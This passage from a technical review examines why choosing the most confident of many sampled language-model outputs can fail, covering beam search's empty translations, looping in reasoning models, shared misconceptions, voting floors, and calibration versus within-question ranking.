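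Zhang and colleagues set a cutoff at the peak and found that less than 0.5% of the model's samples lay above it. If the rate were 0.5%, as for the extreme group in the three-group example, the chance of getting at least one such sample would be 5% in a pool of 10, 39% in 100, 92% in 500 and 99% in 1,000. Choosing the most confident of 1,000 samples would therefore almost always return a text from above the cutoff.

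This calculation assumes independent samples from the model's unmodified distribution, with the same 0.5% rate for every prompt. In fact, the share of samples above the cutoff ranged from almost none for some prompts to nearly half for others. If most of the high-scoring samples come from a few prompts, even 1,000 samples will affect fewer than 99% of prompts, but the affected prompts can go wrong within the first few samples. A text above the cutoff isn't necessarily bad, since ratings just beyond the peak are still close to their best.

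The study is also limited as evidence about today's models. It pooled sentences from different prompts, so the curve doesn't show where quality peaks for any one prompt. The ratings were subjective and measured writing quality, but correctness is what matters when choosing among answers to a mathematics problem.

### The decline under beam search

Machine translation researchers had run into the same problem earlier with beam search, which builds a translation word by word and keeps only the most probable partial translations at each step. The number it keeps is the beam width. A wider beam should find more probable translations, which would also be better if probability were a good guide to quality.

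Koehn and Knowles (2017), in *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation*, found that wider beams improved translations only up to a modest width. Beyond that, quality fell, mainly because the translations became shorter. *Breaking the Beam Search Curse* (2018) gave the problem its name. In an example from the review *Neural Machine Translation* (2019), the model gave a higher score to a German translation that called a woman's husband a former city councillor than to one that also gave his party, the Tories. The shorter translation was fluent but left out part of the meaning.

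In *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, Stahlberg and Byrne (2019) used an exact search algorithm, which finds the most probable of all possible translations. For 51.8% of 2,169 English sentences, the most probable German translation was empty. It was almost always empty for source sentences longer than 40 tokens. The BLEU score, which measures overlap with a human translation on a scale from 0 to 100, was 30.3 for beam search with a width of 10 and 2.1 for exact search. With a larger model, the most probable translation was still empty for 25.8% of sentences.

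The narrow beam never returned an empty translation, because it discards the end marker at the first step if enough first words are more probable. Meister, Vieira and Cotterell (2020) showed in *If Beam Search is the Answer, What was the Question?* that beam search is equivalent to exact search with a heavy penalty on steps much less probable than the best ones available, and an empty translation consists of one such step, the end marker.

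### What sampling can reach

Most-confident selection can return only text that the model has sampled. If the empty translation has a probability of 0.001, ten samples will include it about 1% of the time and 1,000 samples about 63% of the time. A long text may be the most probable of all and still be too improbable to appear in any realistic number of samples. Exact search finds the most probable text whether or not it would be sampled, so its results overstate the failures to expect when selecting from a few dozen samples. However, sampling can produce an empty output that a narrow beam would discard, because the sampler can draw the end marker even when other tokens are more probable.

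Riley and Chiang drew 1,000 samples for each test sentence. On average, the samples were no more repetitive than human translations and only slightly too short, if at all. They concluded that short and repetitive text is a problem of the most probable outputs, not of the distribution as a whole. These averages are reassuring for someone who draws one sample, but they are much weaker evidence about the best-scoring sample of 1,000. If one sample in 1,000 were empty, average length would fall by only 0.1%, but choosing the sample with the highest sequence log-probability could return the empty one whenever it appeared.

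### Loops in reasoning models

Reasoning models write thousands of tokens before they answer, so they have more chances to fall into a loop. In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested open models on AIME, a mathematics competition for high-school students. They counted a response as looping if the same run of 30 words or tokens appeared at least 20 times. At low temperature, a 1.5-billion-parameter model looped in 76% of responses and a related 32-billion-parameter model in 37%. Looping largely disappeared at higher temperatures.

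They also offer an explanation for why loops start. Suppose the next step in the training data is useful 70% of the time and returns to an earlier point 30% of the time. If the model can't distinguish the useful step from four others, it spreads the 70% evenly over all five and gives each a probability of 0.14. Going back, at 0.30, is then the most probable choice, so greedy decoding picks it every time. Once the repetition has begun, the model's confidence in continuing it grows.

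This explanation predicts more loops on questions the model finds hard, which Pipis and colleagues also found. With greedy decoding, OpenThinker3-1.5B, another small open model, looped in 51% of responses to the hardest problems and 13% to the easiest. An average loop rate can therefore hide a much higher rate on hard questions, where choosing the right answer matters most.

Duan, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Circular Reasoning*, compared open and commercial models on ordinary benchmarks and on LoopBench, a set of 700 tasks that they built to provoke loops, such as long divisions and the Tower of Hanoi puzzle. On the 30 problems of AIME 2025, open models looped in 0% to 10% of cases, and nearly all the models that they reached through a commercial service never looped. LoopBench gave much higher rates:

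| Model | Loop rate on LoopBench |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 62.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 30.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, with thinking | 5.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.1, with thinking | 4.7% |

Looping persisted in the reasoning models of 2025, though in the strongest ones it was rare outside tasks designed to cause it. Even a low rate is a concern when many samples are drawn. If 1% of traces for a question loop, a pool of 64 has a 47% chance of containing at least one loop. Duan and colleagues also found that when a loop begins, entropy drops towards zero and the probability of the top token jumps. These changes raise the trace's confidence score under average log-probability, entropy and self-certainty.

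### Remedies

Length normalization, which divides an output's score by its number of tokens, works fairly well in translation. On the roughly half of the test sentences for which exact search finished in reasonable time, Stahlberg and Byrne found that it raised the BLEU score of exact search from 27.2 to 36.4, compared with 37.0 for ordinary beam search. But Koehn and Knowles found that even with normalized scores, quality fell once the beam grew past its best width, which was mostly between 30 and 50.

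Normalization is less useful for long reasoning. A source sentence limits a translation's content and reasonable length, but a reasoning trace can continue in almost any direction. Riley and Chiang found that beam search produced steadily more repetition as they removed more of the source sentence, so a fix that works for translation may fail on less constrained tasks. Normalization can also introduce a new length bias, as *UNCERTAINTY-LINE* (2025) warns, and it clearly does so for a 10,000-token loop.

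An upper cutoff discards traces whose likelihood is suspiciously high. Zhang and colleagues tested one in a method called selective sampling, which favours the more probable of the texts below the cutoff. Raters judged its output worse than that of all the usual sampling methods. One reason was that every prompt had the same cutoff. It removed almost no samples for some prompts, but for others it removed nearly half and left the worse ones. Another reason was that likelihood doesn't fully measure quality. Raters preferred samples drawn at a temperature of 0.7 to unmodified samples with the same total log-probability.

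This wasn't a test of most-confident selection, but a cutoff there would make the winner's score approach the cutoff, instead of the top of the range, as the number of samples grows. Accuracy would therefore approach that of answers scoring at the cutoff, which helps only if the cutoff is near the score where accuracy peaks for that question. Finding that score requires questions with known answers, and it may be different for the next question.

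Discarding traces without a final answer is simpler and requires no knowledge of the curve. It removes empty outputs, traces that stop too early and loops that run into the token limit, none of which would have been useful. This matters most for scores like perplexity, which often favoured responses with no answer in the self-certainty study by Kang and colleagues. Loops that end in an answer need a separate check. A program can count repeated phrases, as Pipis and colleagues did. Duan and colleagues instead trained simple classifiers on the hidden states of two models, and these classifiers distinguished looping from normal text with at least 99% accuracy.

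A filter that misses a few bad traces delays the decline but doesn't prevent it. In the three-group example, removing nine tenths of the extreme traces raises accuracy at 1,024 samples from about 0.005 to 0.48, but accuracy falls back to about 0.005 by 10,000 samples. Stahlberg and Byrne saw a related effect when they banned translations shorter than a quarter of the source sentence. Exact search then often returned translations that were still too short, between 30% and 50% of the source length.

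Filters for missing answers and repetition also fail to remove some of the worst candidates. In the train example, the bare "75" counts as an answer, so it would still win on sequence log-probability. The winner on average log-probability, which ends in 135, would also pass both filters because it is complete, fluent and free of repetition.

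## Confident answers that repeat a common mistake

Some fluent, complete answers are wrong because of an arithmetic slip that other traces are unlikely to repeat, while others repeat a common misconception. If a model gives the same false answer in most of its traces, and with its highest confidence scores, drawing more samples makes that answer more likely to be selected.

### Likely text and true text

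In pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of text, so its probabilities estimate what people write. Wagner and Abend (2026), in *Express Your Doubts*, point out that these probabilities match the world only if the text reports events faithfully and as often as they happen. Text often doesn't do this. For example, people rarely mention that a banana is yellow, which may be why earlier researchers found that language models tend to describe bananas as green.

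Choosing the most probable answer returns a falsehood whenever the falsehood is the more common belief. The rule helps only when the true belief is more common. For example, Wagner and Abend take figures from a survey of American adults in which about 10% said that the Earth is flat. A model that reproduced the survey would say this in one answer out of ten. Choosing the most probable answer would fix that, because far more people say that the Earth is round.

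Later training stages teach a model to give good responses rather than typical text. Wagner and Abend argue that this moves token probabilities even further from the chance of being right. If a model's best guess has a 60% chance of being right, the model is most accurate when it gives that guess every time, with a probability near 1. They see the overconfidence that many researchers have measured as an expected result of training, not a fault in calibration. If they are right, a high token probability shows which answer is the model's best guess, but not how likely that guess is to be right.

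### A question with a popular wrong answer

*On the Truthfulness of 'Surprisingly Likely' Responses of Large Language Models* (Goel, 2023) gives the example of asking a model which fruit Adam and Eve ate, according to the Bible. The popular answer is an apple, but the Bible doesn't name the fruit.

An example with made-up figures shows how average log-probability might score two answers. The mistaken answer "Adam and Eve ate an apple" has seven tokens, counting the end marker. If the first has a probability of 0.5 and the other six 0.95 each, the average is −0.14. A correct answer might be "Genesis only says fruit, though many people think of an apple", with 14 tokens, nine of which have a probability of 0.95. At the other five, the sentence could have continued in several ways, so the chosen token has a probability of 0.3. The average is then −0.46. Much of this difference comes from the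 wording. A hedge like "though many people think" has many equally good alternatives that share the probability, even if the model would never give a specific fruit as the answer in any of them.

Now suppose that 15% of all traces are right and that they mostly have low scores:

| Score band | Typical trace | Share of traces | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest | "Adam and Eve ate an apple" | 10% | 0% |
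| Middle | A longer answer, nearly always about an apple | 40% | 5% |
| Lowest | A hedged answer, sometimes saying that the Bible names no fruit | 50% | 26% |

The accuracy of most-confident selection is

$$A_N = 0.05\,(0.9^N - 0.5^N) + 0.26\,(0.5^N),$$

and coverage is $1 - 0.85^N$. For the majority vote, count every trace as either "apple" or "not named".

| N | Coverage | Most-confident selection | Majority vote |
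|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.150 | 0.150 | 0.150 |
| 5 | 0.556 | 0.036 | 0.027 |
| 15 | 0.913 | 0.010 | 0.001 |
| 45 | 0.999 | 0.000 | 0.000 |

With 45 samples, the pool contains about seven correct traces on average, but the most confident trace is correct in fewer than 1 in 2,000 attempts. Unlike in the three-group example, accuracy falls from the start as the number of samples grows, because traces with higher confidence scores are less likely to be correct across the whole range of scores. Voting also fails, because the wrong traces all give the same answer.

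This depends on correct traces having low scores. But corrections of a famous myth can also be common in training data, and a model trained on enough of them may give the correct answer as confidently as the myth.

### Testing for imitated falsehoods

TruthfulQA, which Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans published in 2021, is the standard test for this kind of error. Its 817 questions cover 38 categories, including health, law and conspiracy theories. The researchers wrote all the questions expecting models to get them wrong, and kept 437 of them because a model did. *DISCO* (2025) gives the example of asking which company makes the best razor a man can get. Models often answer "Gillette", probably because their training data includes the company's advertising slogan.

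Goel's experiment is close to most-confident selection, except that the candidates came from TruthfulQA's own lists of right and wrong answers rather than from sampling. Choosing the answer with the highest sequence probability was right on 36% of questions with the largest GPT-2 and 37% with LLaMA-2 70B, an open model from 2023. Both did worse than chance, since the lists contain 7.6 answers on average, of which about 3.5 are right, and a random choice would be right roughly 46% of the time. Accuracy also fell from 42% to 36% as GPT-2 got larger. Dividing by length raised LLaMA-2 70B to 51% but left the largest GPT-2 at 36%. The results are poor partly because TruthfulQA was filtered for questions that models fail, but accuracy was also only 41% and 43% on the unfiltered questions.

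Recent models do much better. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026), majority votes among groups of models were right on about 85% of TruthfulQA questions and wrong on about 8%, with the rest unanswered. Single models may do worse.

The improvement may also overstate how well models avoid falsehoods in general. *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems* (2026) notes evidence that TruthfulQA questions have leaked into training data. Wording can also give the answer away, because the correct answer to a question about a myth is often a denial. *Judging by the Cover* (2026) tries to remove such clues by writing false answers that also contain negations and hedges. A model can therefore do well on famous myths and still repeat mistakes that few people have corrected.

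### Different models with the same wrong answer

Models share many mistakes about law. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models 305 four-option multiple-choice questions. When models failed a question, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. If they had spread their errors evenly over the three wrong options, two failing models would have agreed a third of the time.

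A majority vote of all 15 models scored 0.843, below the 0.905 of the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro. Yet at least one model was right on 98.4% of questions. Manrique and colleagues conclude that voting doesn't help and that no unsupervised rule can recover the missing answers. Both conclusions go further than the results. The vote beat 11 of the 15 models and scored well above their average of 0.746, so it would help someone who didn't know which model was best. They also tested only one voting rule, which isn't enough to rule out all the others. The 98.4% is a generous upper limit, because with 15 models and four options, some correct answers will be lucky guesses. A few of the hardest questions were also unfair. Two depended on a document the models didn't have, and another contained the answer option "thirty percent (10%)".

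Models also share errors outside law. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models' errors are correlated, more strongly among accurate models and among those with the same developer or base architecture. In the Colombian study, by contrast, models grouped by ability rather than by developer. Both results suggest that polling several strong models gives fewer independent opinions than the number of models polled.

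However, these experiments compare different models. Manrique and colleagues queried each model at temperature 0, so their results don't show what happens when one model answers the same question many times.

### Repeated samples from one model

Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, measured this directly, with eight samples per problem. If $n$ of a problem's samples are wrong and $n_a$ of them give the particular wrong answer $a$, the collision index is

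$$C = \sum_a \frac{n_a(n_a-1)}{n(n-1)},$$

the chance that two wrong samples, picked at random, give the same answer. If four wrong samples agree and a fifth differs, $C$ is 12/20, or 0.6. The main comparison used two sizes of Qwen3, an open model that can answer with or without written reasoning using the same weights. AMC is another mathematics competition, and GPQA-Diamond is a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each.

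| Benchmark | 8B, no reasoning | 8B, reasoning | 32B, no reasoning | 32B, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 0.379 | 0.509 | 0.297 | 0.487 |
| AIME | 0.141 | 0.263 | 0.096 | 0.193 |
| AMC | 0.218 | 0.253 | 0.163 | 0.594 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 0.650 | 0.771 | 0.609 | 0.744 |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.601 | 0.748 | 0.590 | 0.771 |

If a model's wrong answers were spread evenly over the wrong options, two wrong samples would agree at a rate of 0.33 on GPQA-Diamond and 0.11 on MMLU-Pro, which has ten options. Wrong samples from one model agree far more often than this on multiple-choice questions. They also agree fairly often on mathematics problems, which have unlimited possible wrong answers.

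Reasoning increased agreement among wrong answers in all ten comparisons. Reasoning also makes the model right more often, so the increase could come from a change in which problems it gets wrong. Althoubi therefore repeated the comparison on problems that the model got wrong at least twice both with and without reasoning. Agreement was again higher with reasoning in all nine comparisons with enough problems. Reasoning still helped overall, as the share of problems on which fewer than half the samples were right fell from 0.369 to 0.136 on average.

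Confidence may not separate these errors from correct answers. In the 8-billion-parameter model, a higher log-probability for the final answer predicted a correct answer when the model didn't reason, but a wrong one when it did. Althoubi also summarises related experiments by other researchers. In one, the usual way of detecting errors from disagreement among samples had an AUROC of 0.88 for ordinary errors but 0.46 for errors that the model repeated in all 15 samples. In another, samples that disagreed with the majority were as confident as those that agreed. A lone correct trace may therefore not score higher than the wrong ones.

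How often samples make the same mistake depends on the task. Wang and colleagues measured a 17.9-point gain from voting on GSM8K, which *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) cites as a sign that errors there are nearly independent. *Same Scores, Different Decisions* (2026) reports the opposite pattern for questions about legal documents. Across four models, voting over three identical calls to the same model changed accuracy by between −0.40 and +0.41 percentage points. The test had only 30 targets, so it could have missed a modest benefit.

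### Which scores favour wrong answers

Which wrong answers get the highest confidence depends on how one measures confidence. In *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026) compared three measures across seven models and five question sets. The first averages Fu and colleagues' token confidence over the trace. The second combines token probabilities with the network's hidden states, so that doubt at one step carries over to later ones. The third resamples the next part of a trace ten times from the same starting point and counts how often the result is consistent with the original step.

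For each measure, Gani and colleagues labelled the top quarter of wrong answers by confidence as "very high confidence" and checked which datasets they came from. With token confidence, a large fraction of the wrong answers on AIME fell into this group. With resampling, wrong answers on LegalBench, a set of legal tasks, were especially prominent in the group. The LegalBench result would make sense if models often repeat the same legal mistake.

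The labels are relative, so exactly a quarter of the wrong answers count as very confident under every measure. The comparison can therefore show where the most confident errors occur, but not whether one measure produces more of them. Much of the pattern could also come from differences between datasets that affect right and wrong answers alike. For one model, DeepSeek-R1-8B, average token confidence was 0.91 on AIME and 0.67 on LegalBench, on a scale from 0 to 1. Wrong AIME answers could count as very confident just because nearly all AIME answers have high scores. Selection depends on whether wrong traces outscore right ones on the same question, which these figures don't show.

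### The floor under the error rate

Shared mistakes limit what voting can achieve, however many votes there are. Aksu (2026), in *Odds Law*, proves this for voters who are independent except for a shared cause, $S$. Given $S$, each voter is right with probability $p(S)$. As the number of voters grows, the share of correct votes approaches $p(S)$, so the majority is right if $p(S)$ is above one half and wrong if it is below. If $p(S)$ is never exactly one half, then

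$$\lim_{n\to\infty}\Pr[\text{majority wrong}] = \Pr\left[p(S) < \tfrac{1}{2}\right].$$

Repeated sampling fits this model well because the traces are independent once the question and the language model are fixed, so $S$ can stand for the question itself. With two possible answers, the floor is the share of questions that the language model gets wrong more often than right, which Chen and colleagues call hard. With more than two answers, the vote fails on questions where some wrong answer is more common than the right one.

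Suppose traces are right 90% of the time on three quarters of the questions and 20% of the time on the rest. The average accuracy of a vote over very many traces is then 75%, only slightly above the 72.5% of a single trace.

Researchers often describe shared errors by a correlation, $\rho$, between the correctness of two voters. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026), on a mathematics competition for AI systems, uses the formula

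$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1 + (N-1)\rho}$$

for the number of independent votes that $N$ attempts are worth. Eight attempts with a correlation of 0.3 are worth 2.6. In the example above the correlation is 0.46, so no number of votes is worth more than about 2.2 independent ones. But this number can mislead, as Aksu's theorem implies. If accuracy is 90% on half the questions and 60% on the other half, the correlation is 0.12 and the limit is about eight votes. Yet the error rate still goes to zero, because the model is right more often than not on every question. Correlation slows voting down, but only questions with accuracy below one half create a floor.

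Most-confident selection has a floor as well, set by the top of each question's accuracy-by-score curve. If $g_S(u)$ is that curve by percentile and has no jump at the top, then

$$\lim_{N\to\infty}\Pr[\text{selected answer wrong}] = \mathbb{E}\left[1 - g_S(1)\right].$$

If the top-scoring traces for each question are either all right or all wrong, the error floor for selection is the share of questions on which they are wrong. This floor depends only on the top-scoring traces, while the floor for voting depends on which answer is most common, so the two rules can fail on different questions. If 30% of traces are right and they all outscore the rest, selection eventually succeeds where a vote fails. The reverse is true if 70% are right but the highest-scoring traces give a wrong answer. Both rules fail on the question about Adam and Eve.

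### Rewarding surprisingly common answers

One possible remedy is the Bayesian Truth Serum, a method from research on crowds that the economist Dražen Prelec proposed in 2004. Each person gives an answer and predicts what others will say, and the method favours answers that are more common than predicted. Suppose 70% of a crowd says "apple" and 30% says that the Bible names no fruit, but the crowd predicted 85% and 15%. The second answer wins despite being in the minority, because it is twice as common as predicted. This can work because people who know the right answer often also know that most others don't.

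Goel adapted the idea to a single model by dividing the probability of a response $r$ after the question $q$ by its probability after a bare question mark:

$$\tau(r,q) = \frac{P(r \mid q)}{P(r \mid \text{"?"})}$$

If "apple" has a probability of 0.5 after the question and 0.001 after the question mark, its ratio is 500. A correct answer with probabilities of 0.05 and 0.00001 has a ratio of 5,000 and wins. Goel tested this rule on the same TruthfulQA lists:

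| Model | Most probable answer | Most probable per token | Highest ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.52 |
| LLaMA-2 7B | 0.34 | 0.54 | 0.58 |
| LLaMA-2 13B | 0.43 | 0.55 | 0.59 |
| LLaMA-2 70B | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.58 |

The ratio's headline gain for LLaMA-2 is up to 24 percentage points, but it adds only 4 to 7 points over length-normalised probability, a stronger baseline.

The effect also varies by topic. With LLaMA-2 7B, choosing the answer with the highest ratio instead of the most probable answer raised accuracy on ordinary misconceptions from 33% to 73%. It lowered accuracy from 86% to 29% on logical falsehoods, such as whether all real numbers are real numbers, and from 75% to 8% on questions in the misinformation category, where the accepted answer is often "I have no comment". That reply is likely after almost any question, so dividing by its general probability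 greatly lowers its ratio.

A deeper problem is that the ratio lacks the information that makes the original method work, which is how many people hold a mistaken belief about this particular question. A bare question mark only measures how common a phrase is in general, so a falsehood closely tied to the question will also have a high ratio. Using the ratio to choose among sampled traces might also create a new failure that Goel's fixed lists couldn't reveal, since repeating the question's words would raise a trace's ratio whatever answer follows.

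### Checking related questions

Another approach is to check whether a model's answer fits with its answers to related questions. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) showed in *Illusions of Confidence?* why agreement among samples isn't enough. They took 995 questions that a Qwen3 model answered correctly in all 30 samples and added misleading context, such as other speakers who agreed on a wrong answer. Accuracy fell from 100% to 33.8%.

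They then built a set of 2,000 facts with about eight related questions each. Their score multiplies the model's accuracy on the main question by the geometric mean of its accuracies on the related ones. Among the questions with perfect agreement, models resisted pressure better on those with higher scores. When other speakers pushed or hinted at a wrong answer, the Qwen3 model lost 17.6% of its accuracy on the highest-scoring 35% of questions and 28.8% on the lowest-scoring 35%.

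This score measures how stable correct knowledge is, not whether an answer is a popular falsehood. Computing it requires the correct answers, and Xu and colleagues tested it only on questions the model already answered correctly. Someone without an answer key could check whether the related answers fit together, but myths often come with supporting details. A model that says the forbidden fruit was an apple may also link it to paintings of Eve and the term "Adam's apple". A question that tests the myth directly, such as whether Genesis names the fruit, seems more promising, but the person writing it must already know which claim to doubt.

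### Checking against outside evidence

An outside check can help even when most traces are wrong. Aksu shows that if a verifier accepts correct answers with probability $\beta$ and wrong ones with probability $\alpha$, acceptance multiplies an answer's odds of being right by $\beta/\alpha$. On the question about Adam and Eve, 15% of traces are right. If a verifier accepts 80% of correct answers and 20% of wrong ones, an accepted answer is right 41% of the time. Passing two such checks raises this to 74%, and passing three to 92%.

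These figures apply only if each check brings new evidence. Aksu also proves that no number of checks based on the same evidence can beat the best decision that evidence allows. Checking with a second language model that has learned the same myth could even lower accuracy. If it accepts 90% of the "apple" answers and only 60% of the hedged correct ones, the accuracy of accepted answers drops from 15% to 11%. Varying the prompt doesn't supply new evidence either. *Model Capability Dominates* found that giving each attempt a different reasoning strategy, which was meant to make errors less alike, didn't help.

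Manrique and colleagues recommend grounding legal answers in authoritative sources, which would supply evidence from outside the model. A model's own citations can't replace those sources, because only about half of the legal norms that models cited in the study's free-text questions were correct, and some didn't exist. Retrieving documents doesn't guarantee a correct answer either. In an earlier test that Manrique and colleagues cite, commercial legal research tools that look up documents still answered 17% to 33% of questions incorrectly. In experiments by Xu and colleagues, misleading documents lowered accuracy even on questions that the model had answered correctly every time.

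## Why calibrated confidence can still pick the wrong answer

Well-calibrated confidence helps a reader decide how far to trust an answer, but it doesn't help them choose between two answers to the same question that both have 60% confidence. Selection requires a score that is higher for the right answers to a question than for the wrong ones, and even a perfectly calibrated score can fail to meet this requirement.

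### A perfectly calibrated score that can't choose

Suppose a model answers one question correctly in nine of ten traces and another in one of ten. Every trace for the first question has a score of 0.9, and every trace for the second has a score of 0.1. These scores are perfectly calibrated, but they can't distinguish correct from incorrect traces for the same question. *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs* (Taubenfeld, Sheffer and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar example with rates of 95% and 5%.

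The AUROC over all twenty traces also looks excellent. The ten right and ten wrong traces form 100 pairs, with half credit for ties:

| Right trace answers | Wrong trace answers | Pairs | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question 1 | Question 2 | 81 | 81 |
| Question 1 | Question 1 | 9 | 4.5 |
| Question 2 | Question 2 | 9 | 4.5 |
| Question 2 | Question 1 | 1 | 0 |

Across both questions, the AUROC is 0.90, but within each question all the scores tie, so the AUROC is 0.50. Choosing the most confident answer therefore amounts to picking a trace at random, which is right 90% of the time on the first question and 10% on the second, however many traces the model draws.

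This score is calibrated even within each question, so accuracy can't fall as N grows. But accuracy can rise only if the scores differ between traces for the same question.

If calibration holds only across questions, selection can do harm. Take the same two questions with 100 traces each, and let every score be either 0.8 or 0.2:

| | Traces scoring 0.8 | Of these, right | Traces scoring 0.2 | Of these, right |
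|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question 1 | 90 | 80 | 10 | 10 |
| Question 2 | 10 | 0 | 90 | 10 |
| Both | 100 | 80 | 100 | 20 |

When the two questions are pooled, calibration is again perfect and the AUROC is 0.80. But in a large enough sample, the most confident answer always has a score of 0.8, so accuracy falls from 90% to 89% on the first question and from 10% to 0% on the second.

### Pooled and within-question ranking

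Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, splits the pooled AUROC into two parts:

$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{pooled}} = \lambda\,\text{AUROC}_{\text{within}} + (1-\lambda)\,\text{AUROC}_{\text{between}}$$

Here $\lambda$ is the share of right–wrong pairs in which both traces answer the same question. It is 0.18 in the first example but far smaller on a real benchmark. With 500 questions of each kind and ten traces per question, $\lambda$ is 0.00036. Raising the within-question AUROC from 0.5 to 1 would add less than 0.0002 to the pooled figure, if the ranking between questions stayed the same. With one trace per question, $\lambda$ is zero, and the pooled AUROC contains no information about selection.

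Bulut found an extreme case when rebuilding a published type of probe that predicts success from the start of a reasoning trace. After four tokens, the probe had a pooled AUROC of 0.849 but a within-problem AUROC of 0.496. A model has little opportunity to go right or wrong in four tokens, so this is weak evidence about complete traces, but it does show that a probe can have a high pooled AUROC without being able to rank attempts at the same problem. On 192,000 traces from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, an estimate of problem difficulty that ignored the trace being scored reached a pooled AUROC of 0.873.

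The within-question AUROC, by contrast, gives the benefit of a second sample exactly. If a question's traces are right with probability $p$, two traces are both right with probability $p^2$, and exactly one is right with probability $2p(1-p)$. In the second case, selection succeeds with a probability equal to the AUROC, so

$$A_2 = p + 2p(1-p)\left(\text{AUROC}_{\text{within}} - \tfrac{1}{2}\right).$$

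With two samples and $p = 0.5$, an AUROC of 0.65 raises accuracy from 50% to 57.5%, while perfect ranking would raise it to 75%. With more samples, accuracy depends increasingly on the top of the score range, which AUROC barely reflects.

### A probe on the hidden states

*From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (Xi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed comparison of calibration and selection. The study tested two open reasoning models, Qwen3-14B and Ministral-3-8B, on 1,000 questions from each of four factual benchmarks: TriviaQA, EntityQuestions, NQ-open and SimpleQA-Verified. Each model reasoned in writing, gave a short answer and stated its confidence on a scale from 1 to 100.

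The researchers also trained a linear probe for each model. It takes the hidden state $h$ at the last token before the answer and computes $\sigma(w^\top h + b)$, where the sigmoid $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability. They fitted $w$ and $b$ on TriviaQA training questions and used the probe unchanged on the other benchmarks.

The probe's expected calibration error was 5 to 38 times lower than that of stated confidence. The largest improvement was for Qwen3-14B on EntityQuestions, from 0.529 to 0.014, and the smallest was for Ministral-3-8B on NQ-open, from 0.513 to 0.106. Xi and colleagues then drew 32 traces per question and returned the one with the highest probe score. The AUROC figures in this table come from ten traces per question:

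| Model | Benchmark | Pooled AUROC | Within-question AUROC | Highest probe score | Majority vote | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | TriviaQA | 0.948 | 0.743 | 0.778 | 0.771 | 0.879 |
| Qwen3-14B | EntityQuestions | 0.913 | 0.700 | 0.315 | 0.306 | 0.447 |
| Qwen3-14B | NQ-open | 0.826 | 0.587 | 0.458 | 0.492 | 0.695 |
| Qwen3-14B | SimpleQA | 0.705 | 0.561 | 0.074 | 0.077 | 0.246 |
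| Ministral-3-8B | TriviaQA | 0.919 | 0.723 | 0.717 | 0.728 | 0.844 |
| Ministral-3-8B | EntityQuestions | 0.902 | 0.672 | 0.231 | 0.237 | 0.363 |
| Ministral-3-8B | NQ-open | 0.816 | 0.587 | 0.406 | 0.405 | 0.631 |
| Ministral-3-8B | SimpleQA | 0.628 | 0.555 | 0.072 | 0.078 | 0.262 |

Selection with the probe helped a little. A single trace was right 37.6% of the time on average for Qwen3-14B and 32.6% for Ministral-3-8B, and the probe added about three percentage points for each. That closed roughly a sixth of the gap to coverage, although coverage is a generous target because one lucky guess among 32 traces counts as a success.

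Across the four benchmarks, the probe's within-question AUROC was 0.650 for Qwen3-14B and 0.637 for Ministral-3-8B. Ranking answers by how many of the ten traces gave them did about as well (0.637 and 0.669), which helps explain the near tie with majority voting. Stated confidence did worse (0.596 and 0.544). Only about a quarter of the questions had both right and wrong answers among their ten traces, so on most questions the ranking made no difference.

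On TriviaQA, probes on all 40 layers of Qwen3-14B gave selection accuracies between 0.748 and 0.778, so the choice of layer doesn't explain the weak selection. The training data might explain part of it. Xi and colleagues fitted the probe on about 10,000 traces, roughly one for each of 10,000 questions. A probe can do well on such data by separating easy questions from hard ones, and the data contain almost no pairs of right and wrong answers to the same question. A probe trained on such pairs might select better.

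Improving the calibration of the model's stated confidence didn't solve the problem either. The researchers fine-tuned the base version of Qwen3-14B to state the probe's score as its confidence, which cut the calibration error on TriviaQA from 0.178 to 0.024. The most confident of 16 answers was then right 77.8% of the time, against 78.6% for a majority vote. Selection needs differences between traces of the same question, and a variant removed them all by giving every training trace the average probe score for its question. The calibration error on the other three benchmarks still fell further, from 0.113 to 0.099.

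The probe also scored consistently wrong answers higher, on average, than inconsistent ones. In a separate test on MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark, Xi and colleagues asked Qwen3-14B each question with the options in four different orders. The probe's average score was 0.91 when the model chose the same right answer in every order, 0.67 when it chose the same wrong answer in every order, and 0.57 when its usual choice changed with the order. The overall calibration error was still only 0.030, because this measure uses averages over many traces with similar scores, so right answers can offset wrong ones.

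### How other scores compare

Taubenfeld and colleagues had reached a similar conclusion with nine open models on four sets of mathematics and reasoning questions. They drew 30 traces per question and measured how often the right trace in a right–wrong pair scored higher. Before computing calibration error, they rescaled each score to fit the data:

| Score | Calibration error | Right trace ranked higher |
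|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence, 0 or 1 | 0.005 | 52.2% |
| Stated confidence, 0 to 100 | 0.046 | 56.1% |
| Length-normalised probability of the trace | 0.090 | 59.0% |
| Probability of "1" when asked to rate the answer 0 or 1 | 0.030 | 62.3% |

The best-calibrated score was the worst at ranking. This can happen because a model that nearly always rates its answers 1 can have almost perfect calibration if the researcher converts that rating to the model's average accuracy. The last score in the table was the second best calibrated and the best at ranking, so good calibration doesn't prevent good ranking. Taubenfeld and colleagues see the results as evidence that models can judge their own answers. The results do support this, but the effect is small, since even the best score put the wrong trace first in more than a third of pairs.

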